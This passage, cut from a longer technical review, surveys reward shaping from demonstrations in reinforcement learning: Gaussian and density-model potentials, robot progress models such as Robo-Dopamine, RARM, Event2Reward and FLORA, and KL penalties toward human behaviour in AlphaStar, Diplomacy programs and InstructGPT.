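| Inferred reward, static | −7,973 | −94,000 | −44 | 1,432 | 22.3 million |
| Inferred reward, dynamic | −3,494 | −114,000 | −391 | 1,399 | 25.7 million |

The similarity method had a large jumpstart in the maze but earned significantly less total reward than learning without demonstrations. The step penalties gradually reduced its initial preference for the demonstrated route, as they had with HAT. In Mario, it earned more total reward than plain Q-learning, but its final performance was close to the demonstrator's average of 1,224.

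The static version performed best in the maze, despite by far the worst start. It may have started badly because its potential pulled the learner straight towards the goal and into the walls, with a ten-point penalty for each collision. The dynamic version performed best in Mario, where it overtook the demonstrator after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 11,000 for plain Q-learning. Suay and colleagues say that the dynamic version also learned faster in the maze. Its total supports this, but it overtook the demonstrator there after 115 episodes, slightly later than the learner without demonstrations.

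They also varied the length of the Mario demonstrations. Lengthening them from 100 to 500 and then 953 steps raised the total reward significantly each time, but didn't change the final score. Earlier, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015) had compared the Gaussian method with the inferred reward on three small control tasks in *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*. They found that the Gaussian method made good use of local information, while the inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations, as one would expect from a method that averages over all the demonstrations it receives.

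### Rewarding agreement with a policy

If there is already a policy to copy, the software can query it for the action it would choose. *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) gave the learner an advice reward of 1 whenever its action matched an old policy's choice and 0 otherwise. It turned this reward into a changing potential with the same second table of Q-values. A fixed potential of 1 for each matching action worked less well, probably because the learner earns almost nothing for moving from one matching action to the next.

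This approach needs no distance measure, but the policy must produce sensible actions in states its source never visited. In these experiments, the old policies came from programs trained on easier versions of each task. One had driven a car out of a two-dimensional valley before the learner faced a three-dimensional one. Another had balanced a pole a tenth as heavy as the learner's, and a third had played a Mario level without enemies. Brys and colleagues compared their method with policy reuse.

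- With a half-trained driver as the source, policy reuse did worse than learning from scratch, while shaping did better.
- With a half-trained pole balancer, both methods helped, but shaping helped much more.
- With a better pole balancer, policy reuse had a large jumpstart, and shaping took about 600 episodes to catch up.
- With a well-trained Mario player, policy reuse again started better, but shaping finished significantly higher.

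Shaping therefore handled bad advice better but took longer to benefit from good advice. Combining shaping with policy reuse never did worse than policy reuse alone, though in Mario shaping alone did best.

Brys and colleagues also say that shaping guarantees bad advice can't change the best policy. That guarantee fails for their method and for Suay and colleagues' dynamic version, because both rely on Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem on a grid of four squares in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. When the advice rewarded moves away from the goal, the learner never settled on the shortest route, even with much more random exploration. Their corrected version found it, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner given no advice. The method behind the strongest Mario result in the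 table above could therefore have taught the wrong behaviour if the demonstrations had been worse.

### Density models for robot arms

Comparing a state with recorded examples becomes less useful as the number of variables grows, because almost every new state is far from every example. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti, 2020) trains a neural network on the demonstrations to estimate how typical a state and action are, and tests two kinds of network.

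A normalizing flow starts from a simple bell-shaped distribution and stretches it, through a chain of reversible steps, until it fits the recorded data. This gives a probability density p(s, a) for any state and action, and the potential is

Φ(s, a) = c log( p(s, a) + ε )

where c sets the scale and the small constant ε stops the logarithm from falling without limit. The alternative is a generative adversarial network, in which one network invents state-action pairs and another learns to score real ones higher than invented ones. The potential is c times that score.

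Both models can represent a demonstrator who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. They assign a high potential to steering left or right and a low one to the course between them. A clone that outputs a single action might average left and right and hit the obstacle. Wu and colleagues also add the potential back when they train the actor, so the demonstrations shouldn't change which behaviour is best.

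The tests used a simulated arm that had to insert a peg or move an object to a target, with a reward of −1 per step until it succeeded. The learner without demonstrations never found the goal, and a policy cloned from the demonstrations succeeded only from some starting positions. The flow-based learners solved both tasks, while the adversarial version succeeded in four runs out of five.

One experiment used bad demonstrations of a two-dimensional peg task. Some lifted the peg too high, and others pushed it away from the best path at points it had to pass through. Both shaping methods still found the optimal policy. A learner penalized for deviating from the same demonstrations found it only when the penalty had a suitable weight.

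On a real arm, the adversarial version found a good policy in about 200 episodes, while the learner without demonstrations never found the hole. The adversarial version's performance then dipped because it tried to straighten its path and began hitting the holder. The demonstration was a nearly optimal programmed path, so this test doesn't show how the method handles human errors.

These models still need tuning. Wu and colleagues warn that the learner can get stuck in a local optimum if the potential is too sharply peaked around the recorded data. Their flows worked with about 30 variables but would be very slow to train on images.

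### A demonstration as a series of goals

All these methods reward resemblance without regard to timing. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) instead uses the order of the demonstration. It takes a single recording of states, without actions, and makes each state a temporary goal. At step t, the learner's goal is the state the demonstrator reached at step t + 1, and the potential is the negative of the distance to that goal.

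In the row of five squares, a demonstrator who walks straight to the end visits squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The learner starts at square 1 with square 2 as its goal, so its potential is −1. If it moves right, its goal becomes square 3, its potential stays at −1, and with γ = 1 the shaping reward is 0. If it bumps into the wall instead, it is two squares behind its new goal and the shaping reward is −1. The learner loses reward when it falls behind and regains it if it catches up.

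The current goal is part of the learner's input. After each episode, the software stores every move again with three different pairs of goals, taken from states the learner visited. The learner can therefore still learn how to reach places from moves that failed to follow the demonstrator.

Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30, where the learner had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. One demonstration reached the goal, and three ended 2 to 12 squares away. D-Shape learned the optimal route with all four and was faster than plain Q-learning and the other methods tested. It did almost as well when the demonstrations had missing states. Most of the gain came from the potential and the rest from the extra goals, while giving the learner the goal as an input did not help by itself.

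An ordinary penalty for distance from the demonstrator also led to the optimal route when its weight was 1, though more slowly. With a weight of 25 and a bad demonstration, it led the learner away from the optimal route.

The Gaussian method was among the slower methods in this test, but Wang and colleagues had to remove the actions from it, which took away most of its information. Without them, every square on the demonstrated path has the same potential, so walking back towards the start earns the same bonus as walking towards the goal. Of the three values of σ they tried (0.1, 1 and 10), 10 worked best. With σ = 10, even the square farthest from the path has a potential of 0.95, so the bonus is almost the same everywhere.

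D-Shape's distance measure was unusually well suited to the task because it added the horizontal and vertical distances in squares, which on an empty grid equals the number of moves needed. Wang and colleagues leave grids with obstacles to future work.

### Learning to run from video

In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) used online videos to train a simulated runner with two legs and no arms. They hand-marked the positions of the knees and feet, relative to the pelvis, at four moments in each half-stride. For each body part, they divided one by the distance between its position on the runner and its position in the video. The potential is the sum of these values.

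Malysheva and colleagues compared videos of a cartoon character, a computer-game character and a human, and found that the human video worked best. Of the three distance formulas they tested, straight-line distance worked best. With these choices, the learner ran twice as fast as the baseline after 12 hours of training and was still clearly ahead after 24. The baseline was strong, since it combined techniques from the leading entries to a 2017 competition. But they chose the video and the formula by comparing results on the same task, so a new movement might need the same trial and error.

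To test a poor demonstrator, they replaced the video with a runner taken from the baseline after 12 hours of training. The learner shaped by this runner was about as fast as the baseline after 12 hours, and more than twice as fast as the runner after 20 hours. The weak demonstration did little harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

The formula can also give a very large bonus for a tiny improvement in posture. For example, reducing a distance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that distance's contribution to the potential from 10 to 100. The potential has no upper limit, although the proof of policy invariance assumes one.

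### What counts as similar

The distance measure can mislead even in pole balancing. A pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right need opposite pushes, but the two states may be only 0.1 apart after rescaling. With σ = 0.2, their similarity is 0.975. If the demonstration includes only the left-leaning pole, the push used there has a potential of 0.975 in the right-leaning state, where it is wrong. The correct push for the right-leaning state has a potential of 0 if the demonstrator never made it. Reducing σ limits this error but also shrinks the region in which the demonstration gives guidance.

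The problem is worse when the state isn't a physical position. In *Learning from Expert Factors*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a learner to write, one symbol at a time, formulas that predict stock returns, with expert formulas as demonstrations. The symbols for "maximum" and "minimum" have the code numbers 13 and 14, so they are almost the same by numerical distance. Two equivalent formulas can also be far apart because their symbols come in a different order. Zhao and colleagues instead look for sequences of symbols that exactly match part of an expert formula. Their method scored 9.29% higher than existing potential-based methods on a standard measure of how well the formulas rank stocks.

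Far from any demonstration, a Gaussian potential is close to 0 for every action, and the constant ε makes the flow-based potential similarly flat, so the learner has to explore as if it had no demonstrations. A weighted sum of features or a distance to a goal still differs from state to state there, but it may lead the learner in the wrong direction. In a maze, a dead end separated from the goal by a wall can be close to it in a straight line but a long walk away. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites experiments in which rewards based on straight-line distance led learners into such dead ends, and others in which shortest-path length worked better. But the shortest path is usually what the learner is trying to find, which is one reason to learn a measure of progress from the demonstrations instead of choosing a distance in advance.

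## Rewarding progress along a demonstrated task

A progress model is a neural network that estimates from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Researchers train it on recordings of successful runs, then use its estimates to reward a learner for getting closer to the goal. They don't have to choose a distance measure, because the model learns from the recordings what a half-finished task looks like.

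The usual label for each image is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, so frame 50 of 200 gets the label 0.25. These labels require no manual annotation, but they rise at a constant rate whether or not the task advances. Suppose a demonstrator takes ten seconds to put a cup on a shelf and spends seconds 3 to 7 failing to grasp the handle. The label rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while the cup stays on the table, so the model learns to count failed grasps as progress.

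Time labels also never decrease. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that a model trained on them may therefore reward a robot even as it loses progress. Some earlier models learned about setbacks from recordings played backwards, but a reversed recording of someone lifting a cup shows the cup being lowered under control, not slipping out of a gripper.

Near-misses can also earn almost as much reward as successes. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt, giving one unit of reward whenever a model's progress estimate reached a new high. With four earlier models, the failed attempt earned 82% to 97% as much as the successful one.

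### Relative labels and three estimates

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies less on time to measure progress. People mark the moments that separate a task's subtasks, and each subtask counts for the same share of progress, however long it took. In a task with four subtasks, finishing the second always brings progress to 0.5. Within a subtask, progress still increases with elapsed time, so a pause still counts as progress.

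The model compares two moments and predicts the relative change between them, which Tan and colleagues call a hop. If progress goes from p to q, the label is

hop = (q − p) / (1 − p) if progress rises, and (q − p) / p if it falls

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half the remaining distance, so the hop is +0.5. Falling from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half the progress so far, so the hop is −0.5. The software reverses this calculation to convert predicted hops back into progress, so a hop of +0.5 from 0.8 leads to 0.9. The result stays between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted gains directly could push the estimate above 1.

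For each prediction, the model receives a task description, images of the task's start and goal, and images from several cameras before and after the change. Tan and colleagues trained it on 35 million comparisons from about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and people. They taught it about lost progress by presenting a later moment of a recording as "before" and an earlier one as "after".

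While the robot practises, the software estimates progress in three ways and takes the average:

- It adds up the hops from one moment to the next, which captures small changes but accumulates errors.
- It compares the current scene with the start, which gives a stable reference.
- It compares the current scene with the goal, which is most sensitive near the end.

An optional check gives updates less weight when the last two estimates disagree, which they tend to do in unfamiliar scenes. The weight is exp(−αd²), where d is the difference between the two estimates divided by their mean. With α = 20, the value used in one of the simulated experiments, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 get a weight of 0.91, while estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 get 0.11.

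A single human demonstration adapts the model to a new task, but the robot learns the task with more human help. In the real-robot experiments, its policy started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person stepped in during training to correct unsafe actions.

Tan and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on three real tasks. The full version succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the demonstration used for adaptation, success fell to 63.2% because the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones. With only one of the three progress estimates, the success rate was between 62.5% and 70.0%, and it was highest for the estimate that adds up hops.

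### Why raw gains reward waiting

A simple way to use a progress estimate Φ is to reward each gain, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Unlike a potential-based reward, this omits the discount factor on Φ(s′), so later losses don't fully cancel earlier gains. Suppose a robot lifts a part, raising its progress from 0 to 0.9, then drops it 50 steps later, returning its progress to 0. With γ = 0.98, the loss is discounted to 0.9 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33, so the failed attempt still earns a net reward of 0.57.

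Tan and colleagues work out the total for a run that never ends:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The robot can't influence the first term. The rest gives it a small reward at every step, proportional to its current progress, so it can accumulate reward by staying in a nearly finished state.

A robot that was certain to finish would still do so, because a finished task has the highest progress. But it may stop short if the last step is risky. Suppose the robot holds a peg just above its hole, at a progress of 0.9, and a failed insertion would leave it at 0.2 permanently. Waiting earns no further reward. Trying earns 0.1 if it works and loses 0.7 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 87.5%. A separate reward of 1 for completing the task lowers this threshold to 39%, though a cautious robot may still wait forever.

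The potential-based form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), removes the threshold. Waiting at 0.9 now gives a reward of −0.018 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9. A failed attempt also totals −0.9, while a successful one adds the completion reward of 1, so trying is better than waiting, however small the chance of success.

The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant form, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, the largest drop in their tests. They report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there.

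### Faster learning in simulation, better results on robots

The main experiments covered ten simulated tasks and eight real ones, such as inserting a block, folding a towel and putting the cap on a pen. The rollouts in the table are the number of practice episodes a method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: rollouts | Real robots: success | Real robots: rollouts |
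|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cloned from 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Sparse reward | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the progress reward cut the number of rollouts by 29% but hardly changed the final success rate, as expected when a learner can solve the tasks with sparse reward. On real robots, where practice is limited, the progress reward also led to a much better final result. The sparse-reward baseline in the real-robot experiments was ConRFT, the training method that Robo-Dopamine builds on, so the comparison tests the reward fairly directly.

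The 85.0% in the earlier, smaller tests is inconsistent with the 95.2% here. If three of the eight tasks averaged 85.0%, the other five would have to average 101% to produce the overall figure. The smaller tests must have used different conditions, perhaps shorter training, so their results are comparable only with one another.

### Who decides that the task is finished

Policy invariance only guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies under the task reward, and in Robo-Dopamine the progress model supplies that reward too. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the estimated progress reaches 0.95, so it can practise without a person watching for success.

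This makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a peg resting on the rim of its hole looks finished in the camera images and gets an estimate of 0.96. Leaving it there is then an optimal policy, which potential-based shaping preserves. If a person or a reliable sensor supplied the task reward instead, the same error might slow learning, but leaving the peg on the rim wouldn't count as success.

Tan and colleagues tested the model on 180 robot runs, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 167 correctly, or 92.8%, compared with 83.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The general-purpose models in the test often mistook near-misses for successes. Errors could be more common during training, because a learner repeats whatever earns reward and can end up seeking out scenes that the model misjudges. The test also used a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, so it doesn't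 directly measure how often the robot received a false completion reward. The 95.2% success rate suggests that false rewards were rare in these tasks, as long as people judged the final trials.

The guarantee also requires the potential to be 0 at the end of each episode. Tan and colleagues assume in their proof that runs never end, and their reward formula treats the last step like any other. If their software does the same, then, as before, the robot with the peg would try the insertion on its last move only if its chance of success was above about 38%. Nie and colleagues set the potential to 0 in terminal states.

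### Ignoring doubtful estimates

Yang and colleagues propose RARM, a method that withholds reward when the robot's progress is unclear. It needs one recording of the task being done successfully and a network that scores how well two five-frame clips match. The network trains on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, so it needs no robot data. During practice, the software compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the recording and takes the position of the best match as the robot's progress. The robot can therefore move faster or slower than the recording.

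Because even the best match may be poor, the software sets a threshold for each clip in the recording. It takes the highest score the clip gets when compared with every clip in the recording, including itself, and subtracts 0.5. If the robot's clip scores below this threshold, the progress estimate stays where it was. If it meets the threshold and the robot's progress is higher than ever before in the episode, the robot receives a reward of 1. In the shirt-folding comparison, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold and almost twice as much without it, though this was only one pair of runs.

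Yang and colleagues tested the method on a real two-armed robot. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 practice episodes. RoboMeter is a progress model trained partly on comparisons between whole runs.

| Task | Before practice | Sparse reward | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
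| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The gain was largest for folding the shirt, where the robot rarely completed all three stages by chance. When the robot passed the container between its arms, it learned worse with RoboMeter's reward than with sparse reward alone. An operator, rather than RARM, judged whether each practice run had succeeded. The recordings came from successful runs by the robot's starting policy, so these results don't show how well the method handles a human demonstrator's pauses and mistakes.

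RARM's reward is not potential-based and can change which policy is best. It gives a reward of 1 for any new high, whether the step is large or small, so a robot that passes through 20 recorded positions one by one can collect about twice as much as one that skips every other position. A robot can't collect this reward forever, because RARM rewards each level only once per episode. But the robot keeps all the reward it has collected if it drops the shirt. Yang and colleagues also expect difficulty with repetitive tasks, in which similar scenes occur at different stages.

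### Letting progress fall

Event2Reward is designed to notice when a robot drops something. Nie and colleagues keep time labels for successful runs without setbacks and add comparisons from runs in which something went wrong. If a robot drops a cup and later picks it up again, nobody has to decide whether its progress after the drop was 0.2 or 0.3. An annotator only has to mark that it was lower than before the drop and lower than after the recovery. For an image of the dropped cup with estimated progress p, training adds the penalty

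max( 0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m )²

where m is a margin. If the estimates are 0.6 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.1, the penalty disappears once p is 0.5 or lower. During a stall, a similar rule keeps the estimate close to its earlier value.

The comparisons came from 72,592 runs on real robots, about 47,000 of which failed. A language model and human annotators marked the setbacks independently, and reviewers settled their disagreements. Nie and colleagues then tested the rewards on four sets of ten simulated tasks. The table shows average success rates with equal amounts of practice.

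| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| RoboMeter | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward did best on all four sets, while the two earlier models did no better than sparse reward on two of them. The comparison with Robo-Dopamine isn't quite even, because Event2Reward adapted to the tasks with an average of 20 runs per task and Robo-Dopamine with one. RoboMeter used the same 20 runs as Event2Reward, so the amount of data can't explain why Event2Reward did better than RoboMeter.

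After 30 minutes of training on real robots, the method succeeded 60.0% of the time on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for RoboMeter and 23.3% for sparse reward. On three easier tasks, it succeeded 90.0% of the time, compared with 81.7% for RoboMeter and 66.7% for sparse reward.

A separate test on four of the long tasks suggests that the gain comes from comparisons within a run. Success averaged over training was 36.7% with time labels and these comparisons, but 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding comparisons between whole runs to the time labels instead didn't help (19.4%), presumably because knowing which run was better doesn't reveal when progress was lost.

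The comparisons don't work well alone either. A model trained further on them without time labels gave estimates that varied by only 0.002 within a run, too little to guide a learner. Even when a model is trained on both, its progress estimate can fall but often doesn't when it should. That model satisfied only 54% of the required comparisons in new runs with a permanent setback, up from 42% with time labels alone.

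### Potentials written as short programs

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a short program instead of a neural network as the potential. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and the objects in five demonstrations. A language model writes candidate programs that calculate progress from the points' positions, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in them. The system selects for programs whose output rises during the demonstrations and which identify the current subtask correctly.

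Five successful demonstrations provide little information about failure, so the form of the potential matters. A model's output can track time almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of success at the task. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same positions, the correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlation with the correct ranking of successful, partly successful and random runs fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

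FLORA also rewards milestones. An ordinary potential gives a robot that lifts a part and then drops it almost the same total as one that never lifted it, which Xu and colleagues consider a weakness. Their software therefore records the highest milestone m that the robot has reached in the episode and adds

γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

where Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses up to that milestone. The recorded milestone never falls, even if the robot drops the part. Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same by treating the milestone as part of the state, which makes the extra reward another potential difference.

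However, it is hard to give the robot lasting credit and keep the guarantee. In a run that never ends, the robot gradually loses the milestone bonus through a small penalty at every step, like the penalty for waiting at 0.9. If the episode ends and the software sets the potential to 0, the robot loses the rest of the bonus at once. It keeps credit for the dropped part only if the software leaves out this correction, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Milestones may still help by changing when the reward arrives. On two simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues found that learning was faster and steadier with milestones than with the ordinary potential.

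Experiments on a real arm compared FLORA with a sparse reward and with ReWiND, a progress model trained on a large robot dataset and the same demonstrations. After 20 minutes of training, FLORA succeeded in all 20 trials at both opening a box and inserting a peg. ReWiND succeeded in 8 trials with the box and 5 with the peg, and the sparse reward in none. ReWiND caught up on both tasks by 40 minutes. At unscrewing a light bulb, FLORA succeeded in 9 of 20 trials after an hour, while the other two methods never succeeded. The policies also started from demonstrations, 20 for the bulb and 5 for each of the other tasks.

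Xu and colleagues also tested poor demonstrations by adding noise to a scripted demonstrator's actions in a simulated lever task. When up to three of the five demonstrations were noisy, the reward function ranked runs about as well as before. When all five were noisy, its ranking score for objects in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.13, even though its output still rose perfectly with time.

The method can also penalise the robot for moving backward when it needs to. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it out partway before trying again, which lowers the potential. Where policy invariance holds, the robot recovers this loss when it moves forward again, but the immediate penalty may make the manoeuvre harder to discover.

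### Fading the reward out

A progress reward can also be used early in training and then removed. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steadily reduce its weight as the robot practises, arguing that frequent rewards help a weak policy explore but can later draw it towards small local gains instead of finishing the task. Once the weight reaches 0, only the task reward remains, so the progress reward doesn't have to be potential-based to leave the final goal unchanged. The learner still needs enough practice after that to drop any bad habits it picked up.

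Evidence for fading is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten long simulated tasks, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as the baseline. They combined fading with credit gating, which limits how much a failure in one subtask counts against the subtasks the robot has already completed.

| Reward | PPO | PPO with credit gating |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Sparse plus constant progress reward | 81.8% | 89.0% |
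| Sparse plus fading progress reward | – | 89.6% |

Fading the reward instead of keeping it constant added 0.6 percentage points, or three more successes if the test used the usual 500 trials. Credit gating added 9.6 points without any progress reward. The complete AtomicRL system, which also practises difficult subtasks more often, reached 99.0% from a stronger starting policy, compared with 95.4% for PPO. After training in simulation, AtomicRL succeeded in 69.3% of trials on a real robot, compared with 61.3% for PPO, a difference of six trials in 75.

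## Rewarding the learner for staying close to human behaviour

A learner can also earn reward just for acting as people act, whether or not the action advances the task. The starting point is a cloned policy, which supplies the probability h(a | s) that a person would take action a in state s. The learner then receives

r + β log h(a | s)

where r is the task reward and β sets the strength of the bonus. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this bonus is really a charge for unusual behaviour. An action that people take 90% of the time costs 0.11β, and one that they take 10% of the time costs 2.30β.

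Unlike a potential-based reward, this penalty doesn't cancel out over an episode, so it can change which policy is optimal. This is intentional, because the designer wants the learner to give up some task reward to stay close to human behaviour.

### How the penalty changes the best policy

Most systems use a closely related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learner's policy π from the cloned policy h. In a single state it is

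KL(π ‖ h) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / h(a) )

summed over all actions. The divergence is 0 if the two policies match, and it grows as the learner favours actions that people rarely take. Subtracting β times the divergence has the same effect as adding the bonus β log h and a second bonus of β times the entropy of the learner's policy, which rewards varied choices.

For a learner that makes only one choice, there is an exact formula for the best policy. The learner has to maximise

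Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ h)

Consider the policy

π\*(a) = h(a) exp( r(a) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(a) = β log( π\*(a) / h(a) ) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(a) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its human probability times exp(r(a)/β). In a longer task, the same formula holds in every state with the action's Q-value in place of r(a), provided the Q-value includes future penalties as well as future rewards.

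Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but A earns 0.5 and B earns 1.

| β | Learner picks B | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.58 |
| 0.228 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

At β = 1, the learner mostly follows the human habit of choosing A, although B's reward is twice as large. At β = 0.1, the reward outweighs the habit and the learner mostly chooses B. With the plain bonus and no entropy term, the learner would switch abruptly from always choosing A to always choosing B as β fell below 0.228.

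Reducing β to 0 during training makes the task reward the only goal again, much as shrinking ψ does in policy reuse, but it doesn't make up for missed exploration. If the clone gives an action a probability of 0, the best policy avoids that action at every positive β, so the learner may have no experience of it when the penalty disappears.

### Human replays in AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, kept such a penalty throughout its training. A game lasts thousands of steps, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each, and the task reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain that exploration is hard because a learner that has mastered ground units does worse whenever it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so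 it is very unlikely to discover a complete air strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human play, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This policy was the learner's starting point and also the reference for a KL penalty. The learner also often received a reward for following the build order of a randomly chosen human game, meaning the first 20 buildings and units that the player constructed. They state that this was meant to help exploration and keep the learner's strategies diverse.

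A smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, tested each use of human data. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Clone as the starting policy | 1,020 |
| Plus KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Plus human build orders | 1,540 |

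Reinforcement learning that started from the clone added 84 points without the penalty and 464 with it. The penalty therefore helped the learner win, even though it discouraged the learner from departing from human play. Without human data, the learner was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent tested, which scored 418.

After 44 days of training, the full system was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the clone alone was rated above 84%. An agent can therefore outperform most of its demonstrators even under a lasting penalty. No run used a fading penalty, so the experiment can't show whether AlphaStar would have become even stronger if the penalty had faded.

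### Playing Diplomacy with people

In the board game Diplomacy, staying close to human behaviour helps a learner coordinate with human players. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the support order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to rely on shared habits to coordinate their orders.

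*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, where an average player scores 14.3%, one DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games. One SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

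The two programs had apparently learned incompatible ways of cooperating. Even two separately trained DORAs scored only 3.2% and 7.5% when each played alone among six copies of the other. Self-play trains a learner to do well among copies of itself, which is a different task from doing well among people.

Starting from human data doesn't always prevent this. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate the play in more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play. Later researchers describe cooperation breaking down during self-play.

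*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead applies a KL penalty while the program chooses its moves. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from a clone, estimates the results of different combinations, and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of each player's actions. Each player maximises expected reward minus λ times the divergence from the clone, so λ has the same role as β.

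With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone but scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. In a mixed pool of programs, the penalised version scored 32.9% and a version without the penalty scored 31.3%, a small gap relative to the statistical error.

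In chess, search kept close to a clone of human play predicted human moves better than the clone alone. Accuracy for fairly strong players rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, probably because people plan ahead and the clone doesn't. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the search also won over 90% of its games against the clone.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to self-play training. In their program, Diplodocus, each simulated player draws its λ at random, so some play much like the clone and others mainly pursue reward. In real games, Diplodocus still uses this mixture to predict the other players' moves, so it can allow for human habits. After the first turn, however, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it can avoid copying human mistakes.

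The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different ranges of λ. BRBot learned to play against clones without any penalty on its own moves.

| Program | Score among other programs | Score among people | Rank by Elo, of 43 |
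|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores among people have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, which are too large to rank Diplodocus against BRBot or the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players also examined the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as their preferred partner.

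### Language models

InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, is the best-known early use of this combination outside games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its three training steps. The model first learns to imitate responses written by people, which gives a cloned policy. A second network, the reward model, then learns from human judgements which responses people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

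The last step includes a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the penalty applies at every token, which is a word or part of a word. For one token it is roughly

β [ log π(token) − log h(token) ]

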